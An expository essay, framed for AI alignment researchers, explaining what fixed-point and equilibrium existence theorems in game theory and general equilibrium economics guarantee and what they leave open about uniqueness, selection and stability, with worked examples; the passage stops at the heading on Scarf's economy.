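# What equilibrium existence theorems can and cannot tell alignment theorists

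## What does an equilibrium existence theorem say?

An equilibrium is a state of a model in which no participant has reason to change what they are doing, given what the others do. In a market economy, it is a set of prices at which nobody wants to change what they buy or produce and no good runs short. In a game, it is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium existence theorem is a proof that every model meeting certain stated assumptions has at least one equilibrium. In the best-known examples, John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium, and Kenneth Arrow, Gérard Debreu and Lionel McKenzie proved the same in 1954 for a broad class of competitive markets.

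Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, have adopted the concept of equilibrium and the method of proving that one exists. They apply them to idealised agents that reason about one another and to training schemes in which AI systems play against each other. Economists have had about seventy years to learn how much follows from such a theorem.

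### Fixed points

Most of these proofs use a fixed point, which is a point that a function maps to itself: f(x*) = x*. They construct a function that maps each state of the system to the state its parts would choose in response. If no part has reason to leave a state, the function maps that state to itself, so one can look for an equilibrium by looking for a fixed point.

The basic tool is a theorem that the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved around 1910. Let K be a nonempty, compact, convex set in n-dimensional space, and let f: K → K be continuous. Then f(x*) = x* for at least one x* in K. Here K is compact if it is bounded and includes its own boundary, K is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and f is continuous if it has no jumps.

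The theorem needs each of these conditions. The function x + 1 moves every point of the real line, which is unbounded. The function (x + 1)/2 moves every number strictly between 0 and 1, because its only fixed point is 1, which the set excludes. A quarter turn moves every point of a circle, which is compact but has a hole, whereas the same turn of the full disc leaves the centre fixed.

In one dimension the proof takes three lines, though higher dimensions need more advanced topology. Let K be the interval [0,1] and let g(x) = f(x) − x. Then g(0) is at least zero because f(0) can't be below 0, and g(1) is at most zero because f(1) can't be above 1. Since g is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere in [0,1], and f has a fixed point there.

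For example, the function f(x) = 3x² − 2x³ on [0,1] can describe how people in a large town choose between two messaging apps. Let x be the share of residents who use app A, and suppose that every month each resident looks at three people picked at random and uses whichever app most of them use. The chance that at least two of the three use A is 3x²(1 − x) + x³ = 3x² − 2x³, so if x is this month's share, f(x) is next month's.

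The fixed points are the zeros of f(x) − x = x(2x − 1)(1 − x), which are 0, 1/2 and 1. The difference is negative between 0 and 1/2, so the share falls there, and positive between 1/2 and 1, so the share rises. Because f is increasing, a share that starts below 1/2 never crosses it. Starting from 0.4, the sequence runs 0.352, 0.284, 0.197, 0.101, 0.028, 0.002 and on towards zero. Starting from 0.6, it runs 0.648, 0.716, 0.803 and on towards one. The share stays at 1/2 only if it starts there, although individual residents keep switching. The slope of f at 1/2 is 3/2, so a small deviation grows by about half each month.

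Brouwer's theorem applies to this function and guarantees at least one fixed point. Anyone in the town would want to know far more than that, because the theorem doesn't rule out that the guaranteed fixed point is 1/2, the one state the town would practically never be in.

Brouwer's theorem is also limited to functions with a single output. People are often indifferent between several best options, so the natural response to a state is a set of states. Shizuo Kakutani extended the theorem to this case in 1941. Let K be as before, and let φ assign to each x in K a nonempty convex subset φ(x) of K. Suppose also that φ has a closed graph, meaning that if xₖ → x and yₖ → y, with each yₖ in φ(xₖ), then y is in φ(x). Under these conditions, some x* lies in its own image, x* ∈ φ(x*).

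The images must be convex, a condition that is easy to overlook. Let φ(x) be {1} when x is below 1/2, {0} when x is above 1/2, and the pair {0, 1} when x = 1/2. Then φ has no fixed point. If φ(1/2) is instead the whole interval from 0 to 1, x* = 1/2 is a fixed point.

### Nash's theorem

*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proves in about a page that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has an equilibrium, provided players may randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, and payoffs are expected payoffs. A set of mixed strategies, one per player, is a point in a compact, convex space. One point "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a point that counters itself.

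From there it is a matter of checking Kakutani's conditions for the map that takes each point to the set of points countering it:

- The set is nonempty, because a continuous payoff on a compact set has a maximum.
- It is convex, because if two strategies are both best responses, any mixture of them is too.
- The graph is closed, because payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities.

So the map has a fixed point, and the game has an equilibrium. This result depends on letting players randomise. In matching pennies, where one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ, no pair of pure strategies is stable. Mixed strategies fill the gap between the pure ones, as the interval did above.

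At the end of the note, Nash observes that in two-person zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player has the same expected payoff in every equilibrium, but that this need not hold in other games. Suppose two people each choose A or B, and both get 2 if they meet at A, 1 if they meet at B and nothing otherwise. Meeting at A and meeting at B are both equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each picks A with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of only 2/3. The existence proof does not distinguish among the three.

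### From games to markets

Debreu (1974) wrote in *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium* that the observed state of an economy can be viewed as an equilibrium among many agents whose interests partly conflict. He credits Léon Walras with the first general mathematical analysis, in 1874. Walras described the economy as a system of simultaneous equations for demand, supply and their equality in every market, but he gave no conclusive argument that the equations have a solution, as Arrow and Debreu (1954) point out in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*. Having as many equations as unknowns doesn't guarantee a solution. For example, x² = −1 is one equation in one unknown, and no real number satisfies it. A solution can also be economically meaningless. The economist Neisser noticed in 1932 that a popular version of the system could produce negative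 prices or quantities.

Geanakoplos, in *Kenneth Arrow’s Contributions to General Equilibrium*, recounts that John von Neumann and Abraham Wald had both seen that Brouwer's theorem might help prove that an equilibrium exists, but had managed proofs only for special cases. Arrow and Debreu separately read Nash's proof and concluded that a general existence proof must be possible. The first obstacle was that the strategies available to a player in a game are fixed in advance, whereas what a consumer can afford depends on prices, which depend on what everybody else does. Debreu dealt with this by defining a generalised game, the "abstract economy", in which one agent's choices can change the options open to another.

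The model has finitely many commodities, and the same good at another place or date counts as a different commodity. Producer j picks a production plan yⱼ, with outputs positive and inputs negative, to maximise profit p·yⱼ at prices p. Consumer i has an endowment ζᵢ and a share of the producers' profits, and picks the bundle xᵢ that maximises utility within the resulting budget. Prices are nonnegative and, because only relative prices matter, are scaled to sum to one. Excess demand is z = Σxᵢ − Σyⱼ − Σζᵢ, the quantity of each good demanded minus the quantity supplied. In equilibrium every producer and consumer is at an optimum, z* ≤ 0 for every good, and p*·z* = 0. The last two conditions mean that no good is in short supply and any good in surplus is free.

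Arrow and Debreu then add one fictitious player, the "market participant", who chooses p to maximise p·z. An extension of Nash's theorem shows that this enlarged game has an equilibrium, which is also a market equilibrium. Consumers who always want more spend their whole income, so adding up their budgets gives p*·z* = 0. Since p* maximises p·z*, no other price vector can yield more than zero. The vector that sets the price of good h to one and all others to zero yields z*ₕ, so z*ₕ ≤ 0 for every good h.

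Arrow and Debreu include the market participant so that a fixed point of the game has the properties of a market equilibrium, not to model how prices move. The player raises p·z by raising the price of whatever is short. Arrow and Debreu mention that this resembles the law of supply and demand, but they say the resemblance is not the justification for the construction.

When excess demand is a single-valued, continuous function z(p), textbooks often give a shorter proof using Brouwer's theorem. The proof maps each price pₕ to (pₕ + zₕ⁺)/(1 + S), where zₕ⁺ is the larger of zₕ and 0, and S is the sum of all the zₕ⁺. This map is continuous and sends price vectors to price vectors, so it has a fixed point, where pₕS = zₕ⁺ for every good. Multiplying both sides by zₕ and adding up over goods gives S(p·z) on the left and the sum of the squares of the zₕ⁺ on the right. The left side is zero because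 consumers spend what they have, so every zₕ⁺ is zero and no good is in excess demand.

McKenzie published first, with a proof that applied Kakutani's theorem to a model of world trade. Weintraub (2011) notes in *Retrospectives* that McKenzie's paper appeared in *Econometrica* one issue before Arrow and Debreu's and is less well known.

### What the assumptions do

The proof works only because the assumptions supply what the fixed-point theorem needs.

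| Assumption | Its job in the proof |
|---|---|
| Convex preferences: mixing a bundle with a better one improves on the worse of the two | The set of best affordable bundles is convex |
| Continuous preferences | Best choices have a closed graph, provided budgets also vary continuously |
| No increasing returns to scale | The set of most profitable plans is convex |
| No output without input, and no production that can run in reverse | Attainable plans are bounded, so the choice sets can be cut down to compact ones |
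| No satiation | Consumers spend all their income, which gives p·z = 0 |
| Everyone can sell some of every good | No income falls to zero, so budgets vary continuously with prices |
| Complete markets: every good, at every date and place, has a price now | One price vector and one budget per consumer cover all trades |
| Price taking: nobody expects to influence prices | Profit is linear in a firm's own plan, and cost is linear in a consumer's bundle |

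Without convex preferences, an equilibrium may not exist. For example, suppose an economy has one consumer, who owns a bottle of red wine and a bottle of white and wants as many bottles as possible of a single colour. At any positive prices, the consumer can afford at least two bottles of the cheaper colour by selling the other bottle, but the economy has only one. If either colour's price is zero, the consumer wants an unlimited number of bottles of it. So no prices clear both markets. With a second, identical consumer, an equilibrium exists at equal prices, where one consumer takes both reds and the other takes both whites. Convexity is therefore sufficient for existence but not always necessary.

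Arrow and Debreu call the assumption that everyone can sell some of every good "clearly unrealistic", and their second theorem weakens it. With some further conditions, each person need only be able to supply at least one kind of labour that is always productive. They also describe how this could fail. Suppose production needs labour and machines in fixed proportions, and there are few machines. There may then be no wage at which the supply of labour equals the demand, because at any positive wage more people want to work than the machines can employ, while at a zero wage nobody offers to work and firms still want workers.

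Arrow showed in 1953 how to bring uncertainty into the model by treating a good as a different commodity in each possible state of the world. In Geanakoplos's example, an apple in New York counts as a different good depending on how much it is snowing in Paris. This barely changes the mathematics, but an enormous number of markets must then exist for markets to be complete.

### Whether an equilibrium is good is a separate theorem

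Economists' case for competitive markets rests on two other results, the welfare theorems. Arrow and Debreu independently proved them in 1951, three years before the existence proof. An allocation is Pareto optimal if no feasible change makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. The first welfare theorem is that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto optimal. The second is that, given convexity and some technical conditions, every Pareto-optimal allocation can be a competitive equilibrium after a suitable redistribution of wealth.

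Geanakoplos gives a short proof of the first theorem. If some other allocation were better for everyone, each consumer's new bundle would cost more than that consumer's income at the equilibrium prices, because otherwise the consumer would have bought it already. The new allocation would therefore cost more than all incomes combined. But firms are already earning the most they can at those prices, so no feasible production plan could pay for it, and the allocation is impossible. The proof doesn't use a fixed point or need convexity. It also doesn't show that an equilibrium exists, since the theorem would be vacuously true of an economy without one.

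An equilibrium can also exist without being efficient. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects does better by confessing whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to confess, although both would be better off if both kept quiet. Geanakoplos reports that market equilibria are no longer efficient once some of the markets for risk are missing. Typically, everyone could have ended up better off even by trading the existing securities differently. Pareto optimality is also a weak requirement. An economy in which one person owns almost everything can meet it, as long as giving anything to the others would make that person worse off.

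### Why the same proofs turn up in agent foundations

Agent foundations is mathematical research on what idealised reasoning and decision-making agents are and how they behave. Its existence problems come from circularity. If two programs each act on a prediction of the other, researchers have to show that a consistent pair of predictions exists before asking what the programs will do.

Sometimes no equilibrium exists. For example, if a program receives a prediction of its own output, 0 or 1, and returns the opposite, neither prediction can be right. But if the prediction is instead a probability p that the output is 1, and the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − p, then p = 1/2 is correct. Mixed strategies solve the same problem in games by letting players randomize. The same idea is behind reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about the output probabilities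 of programs that can themselves consult the device.

### The logical form, and what it leaves open

Each of these theorems has the form "for every model M that meets assumptions A, there is an x such that B holds of x in M", or in symbols, ∀M [A(M) → ∃x B(M, x)]. In Nash's theorem, A is "M is a finite game" and B is "each strategy in x is a best response to the others".

Knowing that such an x exists is useful because a model with no equilibrium can't support any conclusion about what happens in equilibrium. Arrow and Debreu argue that calling the competitive model a reasonably accurate description of reality "presupposes that the equations describing the model are consistent with each other". The Nobel Prize press release on Debreu's award similarly describes the achievement as settling whether the theory was logically consistent.

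Unlike an existence theorem, the first welfare theorem is a claim about every equilibrium: for all x, if x is an equilibrium, then x is efficient. Anyone who wants to rely on an outcome being efficient, safe, or honest needs either a claim about every equilibrium or a separate reason to expect a particular one. An existence theorem provides neither. Arrow and Debreu stated in their introduction that they had investigated neither uniqueness nor stability, and that studying stability would require specifying how markets move.

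The messaging-app function shows how much remains open once existence is settled.

- How many equilibria are there? Here three, but f(x) = x meets Brouwer's conditions as well, and every point is a fixed point of it. For markets, the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem of the 1970s showed that the usual assumptions about individuals restrict total excess demand so little that they can't force a single equilibrium.
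- Which one occurs? A town that starts at 0.49 ends up with nobody on app A, and one that starts at 0.51 ends up with everybody on it. The answer lies in the town's history, which is not among the theorem's assumptions.
- Does anything lead there? Nothing leads to 1/2. Uniqueness wouldn't help by itself, either: f(x) = 1 − x has 1/2 as its only fixed point, and a start at 0.2 alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever.
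- Can anyone compute it? In one dimension, repeatedly halving the interval and keeping a half on which f(x) − x changes sign closes in on a fixed point. With thousands of prices that trick is gone, and the classic proofs of Brouwer's theorem show only that the absence of a fixed point would be contradictory.
- Is it good? If app A leaks its users' messages, x = 0 is a much better place to end up than x = 1. Both are fixed points.
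- Could an observation count against it? Suppose a researcher knows only that f is continuous on [0,1] and that the town is in equilibrium, and then measures a share of 0.37. That fits, because the constant function f(x) = 0.37 meets the conditions, and so would any other number between 0 and 1. A prediction that could fail needs more knowledge of f than the existence theorem asks for.

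## Why could economists not show that equilibrium is unique?

Arrow and Debreu proved that a competitive market has at least one equilibrium but left open whether it could have more. If it has several, someone who knows everybody's tastes and possessions still can't predict prices. Economists looked for reasonable assumptions that would rule out multiple equilibria, but in the early 1970s they found that the usual assumptions about rational consumers were not enough.

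### The excess demand function

Most of this work studies an exchange economy, in which consumers trade what they already own and nothing is produced. At prices p, consumer i can spend up to the value of their endowment eᵢ and picks the best bundle xᵢ(p) they can afford. The consumer's excess demand is zᵢ(p) = xᵢ(p) − eᵢ, which is positive for goods they buy and negative for goods they sell. The market's excess demand z(p) is the sum of zᵢ(p) over all consumers. If people always want more of every good, nothing is free in equilibrium, so p is an equilibrium exactly when z(p) = 0.

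The number of equilibria therefore depends on the shape of z. Four of its properties follow from individual choice:

- **Continuity.** With continuous, strictly convex preferences, each consumer has one best bundle, which changes without jumps as prices change.
- **Homogeneity of degree zero.** Doubling all prices also doubles all incomes, so nobody's options change and z(2p) = z(p). "Unique" therefore means unique up to scale, and one price can be fixed at 1.
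- **Walras's law.** Everyone spends their whole income, so p·z(p) = 0 at all prices, in equilibrium or not.
- **Boundary behaviour.** As one price falls towards zero and the others stay put, demand for that good grows without limit.

None of these makes demand for a good fall whenever its price rises.

### Two people, three equilibria

Toda and Walsh (2024), in *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium*, give an example with only two people and two goods. In a numerical version of it, Ann and Ben each own 10 kilos of rice and 10 kilos of beans. The benefit from x kilos of either food is u(x) = x − x²/30, which rises until x reaches 15. Ann gives beans a weight of 9/10 and rice 1/10, and Ben does the reverse. A kilo of rice costs 1 and a kilo of beans costs p.

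The amounts they want of each food add up to the 20 kilos available when (p − 1)(9p² − 32p + 9) = 0, which has three solutions.

| Price of beans | Ann's rice and beans | Ben's rice and beans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 8.5 and 14.8 | 11.5 and 5.2 |
| 1 | 6 and 14 | 14 and 6 |
| 3.25 | 5.2 and 11.5 | 14.8 and 8.5 |

There are three equilibria because a higher price for beans can increase the total demand for them. When the price rises from 1 to 1.5, Ann cuts back from 14 kilos of beans to 13.3. But Ben sells beans, so the higher price makes him richer. He already has nearly all the rice he can enjoy, so he keeps 7.1 kilos of his beans instead of 6. Together they now want 20.4 kilos, more than the 20 available. At a price of 4 they want only 19.8, so demand must equal supply again at some price between 1.5 and 4. By symmetry, there is also an equilibrium at a price below 1.

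If u is logarithmic instead, p = 1 is the only equilibrium. Toda and Walsh call quadratic utility "arguably pathological", because it implies that people put less money into risky assets as they get richer. But they also report examples with three equilibria under constant relative risk aversion, a much more common family of utility functions in which people put the same share of their wealth at risk whether they are rich or poor. If two such people differ only in their endowments and in the weights they give two goods, there can be multiple equilibria only if their relative risk aversion is above 2.

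### Conditions that would be enough

One sufficient condition for uniqueness is that all goods are gross substitutes, meaning that raising the price of one good always raises excess demand for every other good. Suppose that two price lists, p and q, are both equilibria and aren't multiples of each other. We can scale p until no price in p is above the corresponding price in q and one good, say rice, costs the same in both. If we then raise the other prices from p to q, one at a time, each increase raises excess demand for rice. Excess demand for rice was zero at p, so it is positive at q, and q can't be an equilibrium.

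Rational people don't have to behave this way. People who use printers and ink together buy less ink when printers get more expensive. Ann and Ben violate the condition because the price of beans affects Ben's income. When that price rises from 1 to 1.5, their combined demand for rice falls.

Another sufficient condition is that the whole market obeys the weak axiom of revealed preference. The trade z(p) chosen at prices p is affordable at prices q if q·z(p) ≤ 0. The axiom requires that if z(p) is affordable at q and z(q) is affordable at p, the two trades are equal. Every consumer in the standard model obeys it, because someone with a single best choice can't choose different trades at p and q if both trades are affordable at both prices.

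Suppose the market's excess demand z also obeys the weak axiom of revealed preference. Let p and q be equilibrium price vectors, and let r be any weighted average of them. By Walras's law r·z(r) = 0, so p·z(r) and q·z(r) can't both be positive. Say p·z(r) ≤ 0. Since z(p) = 0, r·z(p) = 0 too, and the axiom gives z(r) = z(p) = 0. Every price vector between two equilibria is therefore an equilibrium. But in almost all economies equilibria are isolated points, so there can be only one.

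But even if each person obeys the axiom, their combined demand can violate it. At p = 1.5, Ann and Ben jointly want 0.39 kilos more beans and 0.59 kilos less rice than they own. They could also have afforded that change at p = 1, but there they jointly wanted exactly what they owned. Since both options are affordable at both prices, a single rational consumer would not choose one at p = 1 and the other at p = 1.5.

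Some assumptions about individuals guarantee a unique equilibrium. One is that utility is a sum of separate terms for each good and relative risk aversion never exceeds 1, which makes all goods gross substitutes. Another is that everyone has the same homothetic preferences, so that they divide their budget between goods in the same proportions at any income and the market behaves like one consumer. Few economists would defend either assumption as a description of people in general. According to *On the Uniqueness and Stability of the Equilibrium Price in Quasi-Linear Economies* (2022), gross substitutes does not guarantee uniqueness in an economy with production, and if the weak axiom fails, it is easy to find a technology that produces several equilibria.

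### The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem

Hugo Sonnenschein asked whether rational choice implies anything about market excess demand beyond continuity, homogeneity and Walras's law. Rolf Mantel and Debreu completed the answer in 1974. Toda and Walsh state Debreu's version, which in words is as follows.

Suppose there are J goods, with prices scaled to sum to one. Let f be any continuous function that assigns a vector of J numbers to each strictly positive price vector p, such that p·f(p) = 0. Then for every ε > 0 there are J consumers, with continuous, strictly convex and monotone preferences, whose total excess demand equals f(p) whenever every price is at least ε.

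So some group of rational consumers can generate an f with five zeros, or five hundred. According to *Monodromy of Walrasian Equilibrium Prices* (Loi and Matta, 2026), Mantel's construction used up to two consumers per good, and Debreu later needed only one. The result also holds with more consumers than goods.

Chiappori and Ekeland, in *Individual Excess Demands*, give a short proof for smooth f that combines two facts. The first is that if zᵢ(p) is the excess demand of a rational consumer and μ(p) is a well-behaved positive function, then μ(p)zᵢ(p) is the excess demand of another rational consumer. This is plausible because revealed preference depends on whether q·zᵢ(p) is positive, and multiplying by a positive number doesn't change that.

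The second fact is that, with J suitably chosen consumers, any vector perpendicular to p is a sum of positive multiples of their excess demands. Walras's law makes z(p) perpendicular to p, so it lies in the space of these vectors, which has J − 1 dimensions. The consumers' excess demands must point in directions that surround the origin of this space, like three arrows at 120 degrees in a plane. This is easy to arrange by letting each consumer own a single good, sell some of it and buy all the others.

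With two goods, the space is a line. Suppose that at some price Ann wants to buy 1 kilo of beans, Ben wants to sell 1 kilo, and the target f is an excess demand of 3 kilos. We can reach the target by replacing Ann with someone who wants four times as much. If we choose multipliers for Ann and Ben in this way at every price, and the multipliers vary smoothly, the two new consumers generate f exactly. With J goods, the proof needs J consumers because J − 1 arrows can't surround the origin.

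The proof constructs preferences and endowments to fit the excess demand function f. It shows that rationality doesn't imply a unique equilibrium, but it gives no reason to think that real people have those preferences or that real markets have many equilibria.

### Where "anything goes" stops

The theorem lets economists choose the excess demand function freely only where every price is at least ε, so "anything goes", as they often sum it up, is too strong. Suppose f is an excess demand for 1 kilo of beans at every price, with an excess supply of rice of equal value. This f is never zero. By the theorem, there are two consumers whose total excess demand equals f wherever both prices are at least ε. But these consumers also meet the conditions of the existence theorem, so at some prices their excess demand is zero and therefore differs from f. At least one of those prices must be below ε.

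Castro and Gothen (2025) point out in *Walrasian equilibria are almost always finite in number* that the theorem does not hold on the full set of positive prices. They prove that as the price of one good goes to zero with the others fixed, excess demand for that good must go to infinity while excess demand for every other good stays bounded. A function that violates either condition can't be a market's excess demand over the full set of prices, whatever consumers one chooses.

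Requiring functions to behave properly near the boundary doesn't make equilibrium unique. For functions that meet this condition, Andreu Mas-Colell proved a version of the theorem, which Buchner (2025) restates in *Critical Mathematical Economics and Progressive Computer Science*. For each such function f, there is an economy whose excess demand matches f away from the boundary and whose only equilibria are the zeros of f. An economy can therefore still have three equilibria, or even 101, at ordinary prices.

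A more useful limit of the theorem is that it places almost no restrictions on consumers' characteristics. Toda and Walsh list three kinds of assumption it does not cover: numerical bounds on utility functions, restrictions on which preferences go with which endowments, and limits on the number of goods or people. Economists who prove uniqueness today usually make one of these assumptions.

### Identical preferences don't help

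The theorem holds even when every consumer has the same preferences. *Market Excess Demand in Exchange Economies with Identical Preferences and Collinear Endowments* (Kirman and Koch, 1986) proves this for collinear endowments, meaning that each person owns a fixed share of everything, so relative incomes don't depend on prices. Such economies can still generate any given excess demand function, except at prices arbitrarily close to the boundary.

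*Three Lectures on the Walrasian Hypotheses for Exchange Economies* (Brown 1997) states their theorem for income shares chosen in advance, which can be as close together as one likes provided no two are equal. Differences in income replace differences in taste as the source of variation in demand, because a poor household and a slightly richer one with the same preferences can spend an extra pound on different things. If incomes were equal as well, market demand would be one consumer's demand multiplied by the number of consumers, and it would obey the weak axiom.

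Kirman and Koch's result also shows how little one can relax the known conditions. Collinear endowments and homothetic preferences together guarantee a unique equilibrium. Kirman and Koch kept collinear endowments but dropped homothetic preferences, and showed that uniqueness can then fail even if all consumers have the same preferences. Mantel had shown in 1976 that it can also fail if preferences are homothetic but endowments vary freely. Gjerstad (1996) showed in *Multiple Equilibria in Exchange Economies with Homothetic, Nearly Identical Preferences* that this can happen even when consumers' preferences are almost the same.

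### What survived: a finite, odd number

Debreu wrote in 1974 that global uniqueness had turned out to be too strong a requirement, and that local uniqueness had replaced it over the previous five years. His central result, proved in 1970, assumes that demand functions are differentiable. An economy is regular if, at every equilibrium, the matrix of derivatives of excess demand is invertible, with one good left out and its price fixed. With two goods, this means that the excess demand curve has a nonzero slope wherever it equals zero. For given demand functions, the endowments that make an economy fail to be regular have measure zero, so endowments drawn at random from a continuous distribution would give a regular economy with probability one. Under a further condition on demand near the boundary, a regular economy has finitely many equilibria.

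Ann and Ben's economy becomes critical if the smaller weight rises from 0.1 to about 0.146. At that weight, the three equilibria merge at p = 1, where the curve is flat. The economy has three equilibria when the weight is slightly lower and one when it is slightly higher.

Debreu wanted equilibria to change continuously with the economy, as well as to be finite in number. If they could jump, he argued, the slightest error in measuring an economy might lead to an entirely different set of predictions. In a regular economy, each equilibrium moves smoothly when endowments change a little, and *The Local Uniqueness of Equilibria* (Dierker and Dierker, 1972) showed that small changes leave the number of equilibria the same.

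Egbert Dierker also showed in 1972 that the number of equilibria is odd. With two goods, excess demand for beans is positive when beans are very cheap and negative when they are very expensive. A curve that starts above zero, ends below it and never merely touches it must cross it an odd number of times. For more goods, one assigns each equilibrium an index of +1 or −1. The indices sum to +1, so equilibrium is unique if every equilibrium has index +1. In the example, the indices are +1, −1 and +1, with −1 where demand for beans slopes upward. Buchner reports Mas-Colell's conclusion that the general assumptions about an exchange economy yield no stronger restriction on the set of equilibria.

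The result that the number of equilibria is finite depends on having finitely many goods and people. Toda and Walsh describe models with an endless succession of generations in which money has value only because the next generation will accept it. If such a model has an equilibrium in which the value of money is constant and positive, it also has a continuum of equilibria in which that value shrinks to zero.

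### Evidence that could contradict the model

Brown and Matzkin (1996) showed in *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold* that market data can contradict the theory even if almost any excess demand function is possible. The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem holds endowments fixed and varies prices, but an observer sees a different equilibrium price each year, together with that year's incomes and total supplies.

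Suppose a rich household receives 90% of all income in two successive years.

| | Rice harvest | Bean harvest | Rice price | Bean price | Rich household's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 45 |
| Year 2 | 10 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 45 |

The rich household can't have eaten more than the whole harvest, so what it ate in year 2 would have cost at most 2·10 + 20 = 40 in year 1, when it had 45 to spend. Likewise, what it ate in year 1 would have cost at most 40 in year 2. Each year it could have bought what it ate in the other year and had money left over, but it chose something else. No fixed preferences can explain both choices if the household always wants more, so the data contradict the model. Without the income figures, the data would be consistent with the model, because a rice lover might have had most of the income in year 1 and a bean lover in year 2.

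Brown and Matzkin's general method is to write every condition that equilibrium imposes on the data as a system of polynomial inequalities, with unknowns such as individual consumption and utility levels. An algorithm can then eliminate the unknowns, which leaves conditions on prices, incomes and total endowments. In the same way, for nonzero a, ax² + bx + c = 0 has a real solution for x exactly when b² − 4ac ≥ 0, a condition that doesn't contain x. The elimination could have shown that no data fit the model, or that all data do. Brown notes that the existence theorem rules out the first outcome, though a single worked example of an equilibrium would also have done so. An example much like the one above rules out the second.

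This answers the charge that the theory is empty, but only to a limited extent. It requires data on individual incomes, and the algorithm can be impractically slow for large data sets. It also doesn't help show that equilibrium is unique. Brown and Chris Shannon found that, if relative incomes don't depend on prices, any finite data set that fits the model also fits a version in which the observed equilibria are locally unique, so data can't test local uniqueness. Brown avoids the problem of multiple equilibria by asking only whether the observed prices could be an equilibrium, and writes that "it is only ex-ante that uniqueness is a problem".

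### Redistribution when there are several equilibria

The second welfare theorem suggests a division of labour in which the government first redistributes wealth and the market then finds an efficient allocation. In *Yquilibrium* (2023), the government selects the allocation it wants by giving each person a suitable share of every good. Ackerman (1999), in *Still Dead After All These Years*, objects that this approach tacitly assumes the desired equilibrium is unique and stable, since otherwise the market might end up at a different one.

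Suppose Ann starts with 12 kilos of each food and Ben with 8. The government wants to treat them alike and aims for the equilibrium at p = 1, so it moves 2 kilos of each food from Ann to Ben. Each now owns 10 kilos of each food, and the market has the three equilibria in the first table. At a bean price of 3.25, Ann gets less of both foods than the government intended and Ben gets more. At 0.31, the reverse happens. All three outcomes are Pareto optimal, so we can't expect the intended one on grounds of efficiency. It is the least likely of the three, because a bean price slightly above 1 leaves beans in short supply, which would normally push the price up further.

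The government could avoid this by choosing the endowments differently. As *The Economy's Potential* (2022) explains, an equilibrium remains an equilibrium after any change in endowments that leaves everyone's budget the same at the equilibrium prices. At p = 1, moving t kilos of rice from Ann to Ben and t kilos of beans from Ben to Ann changes neither budget. The equilibrium condition becomes (p − 1)(9p² − (32 − 8t)p + 9) = 0, and the two unwanted solutions disappear once t reaches 1.75. At t = 4, Ann and Ben start with the intended allocation and don't need to trade. But the government must know their preferences to work out how large t should be, and using a market was appealing because the government wouldn't need to know them.

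Redistributing in small steps and tracking the equilibrium along the way doesn't necessarily help either. Loi and Matta construct economies with three or more goods in which three consumers' endowments change gradually, with total endowments and all preferences fixed, until everyone owns what they owned at the start. If you follow an equilibrium price continuously around this loop, you can end at a different equilibrium price from the one you started with. Two reforms that end with the same distribution of wealth can therefore lead to different predicted prices, depending on the order of the steps. Loi and Matta don't claim that this is common, and they prove that it can't happen with only two goods.

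## Why could economists not show that markets reach equilibrium?

Ann and Ben's market would drift away from a bean price of 1 only if shortages push prices up. Arrow and Debreu's model doesn't imply that they do, because everyone in it takes prices as given and nobody changes them. To find out whether a market reaches equilibrium, economists had to add a rule for how prices change when the market is out of equilibrium, then work out where prices end up. The first rule they tried leads to equilibrium under strong assumptions but not in general, and the rules that always lead there need an enormous amount of information.

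### Tâtonnement

The first rule goes back to Walras, who called it tâtonnement, French for "groping". Economists usually describe it with an imaginary auctioneer, who calls out a list of prices and asks everyone what they would buy and sell. The auctioneer then raises the price of whatever is short, lowers the price of whatever is in surplus, and asks again. Nobody trades until all markets clear. In the simplest version, each price changes at a rate equal to the excess demand for its good:

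dp/dt = z(p)

By Walras's law, p·z(p) = 0, so the sum of the squared prices never changes. Prices therefore can't all rise or fall together, and only relative prices remain to be determined.

With two goods there is only one relative price, and tâtonnement always reaches an equilibrium. There is a shortage of beans when they are very cheap and a surplus when they are very expensive, so a rising or falling price must eventually reach an equilibrium. In Ann and Ben's economy, a bean price that starts at 1.1 rises to an equilibrium at 3.25, and one that starts at 0.9 falls to an equilibrium at 0.31. With three goods there are two relative prices, and the prices can circle an equilibrium without reaching it.

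Block, Arrow and Hurwicz (1959) proved in *On the Stability of the Competitive Equilibrium, II* that, for any number of goods, tâtonnement converges from any starting point if all goods are gross substitutes. The reason is much the same as for uniqueness. Suppose rice has the highest ratio of current price to equilibrium price. If we again scale one price list until rice costs the same in both, every other good costs no more than at equilibrium and at least one costs less, so rice is in surplus and its price falls. By the same argument, the good with the lowest ratio is in shortage, and its price rises. The highest and lowest ratios move toward each other until all prices are in their equilibrium proportions.

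This argument uses only the direction in which prices move, so Block and colleagues were able to prove convergence for any continuous rule that raises the prices of goods in short supply and lowers the prices of goods in surplus, however fast it changes them.

The weak axiom of revealed preference also guarantees convergence if the whole market satisfies it. Let p* be the equilibrium. The equilibrium trade z(p*) is zero, so it is affordable at any prices p. If p is not an equilibrium, the axiom implies that z(p) is not affordable at p*, so p*·z(p) > 0. The squared distance between p and p* changes at the rate 2(p − p*)·z(p) = −2p*·z(p), which is negative, so prices always get closer to equilibrium. Both conditions that make equilibrium unique in an exchange economy therefore also make tâtonnement converge to it.

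These results gave economists hope for a general theorem. *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (Scarf, 1960) reports that they had also proved convergence in a few special cases, such as an economy with one consumer, and that nobody had yet produced an example of global instability. Economists had many examples of unstable equilibria, but they often hadn't checked that any group of consumers could generate the demand functions. An unstable equilibrium also doesn't show that prices fail to reach equilibrium, because they may move to a different one, as they do with Ann and Ben.

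### Scarf's economy

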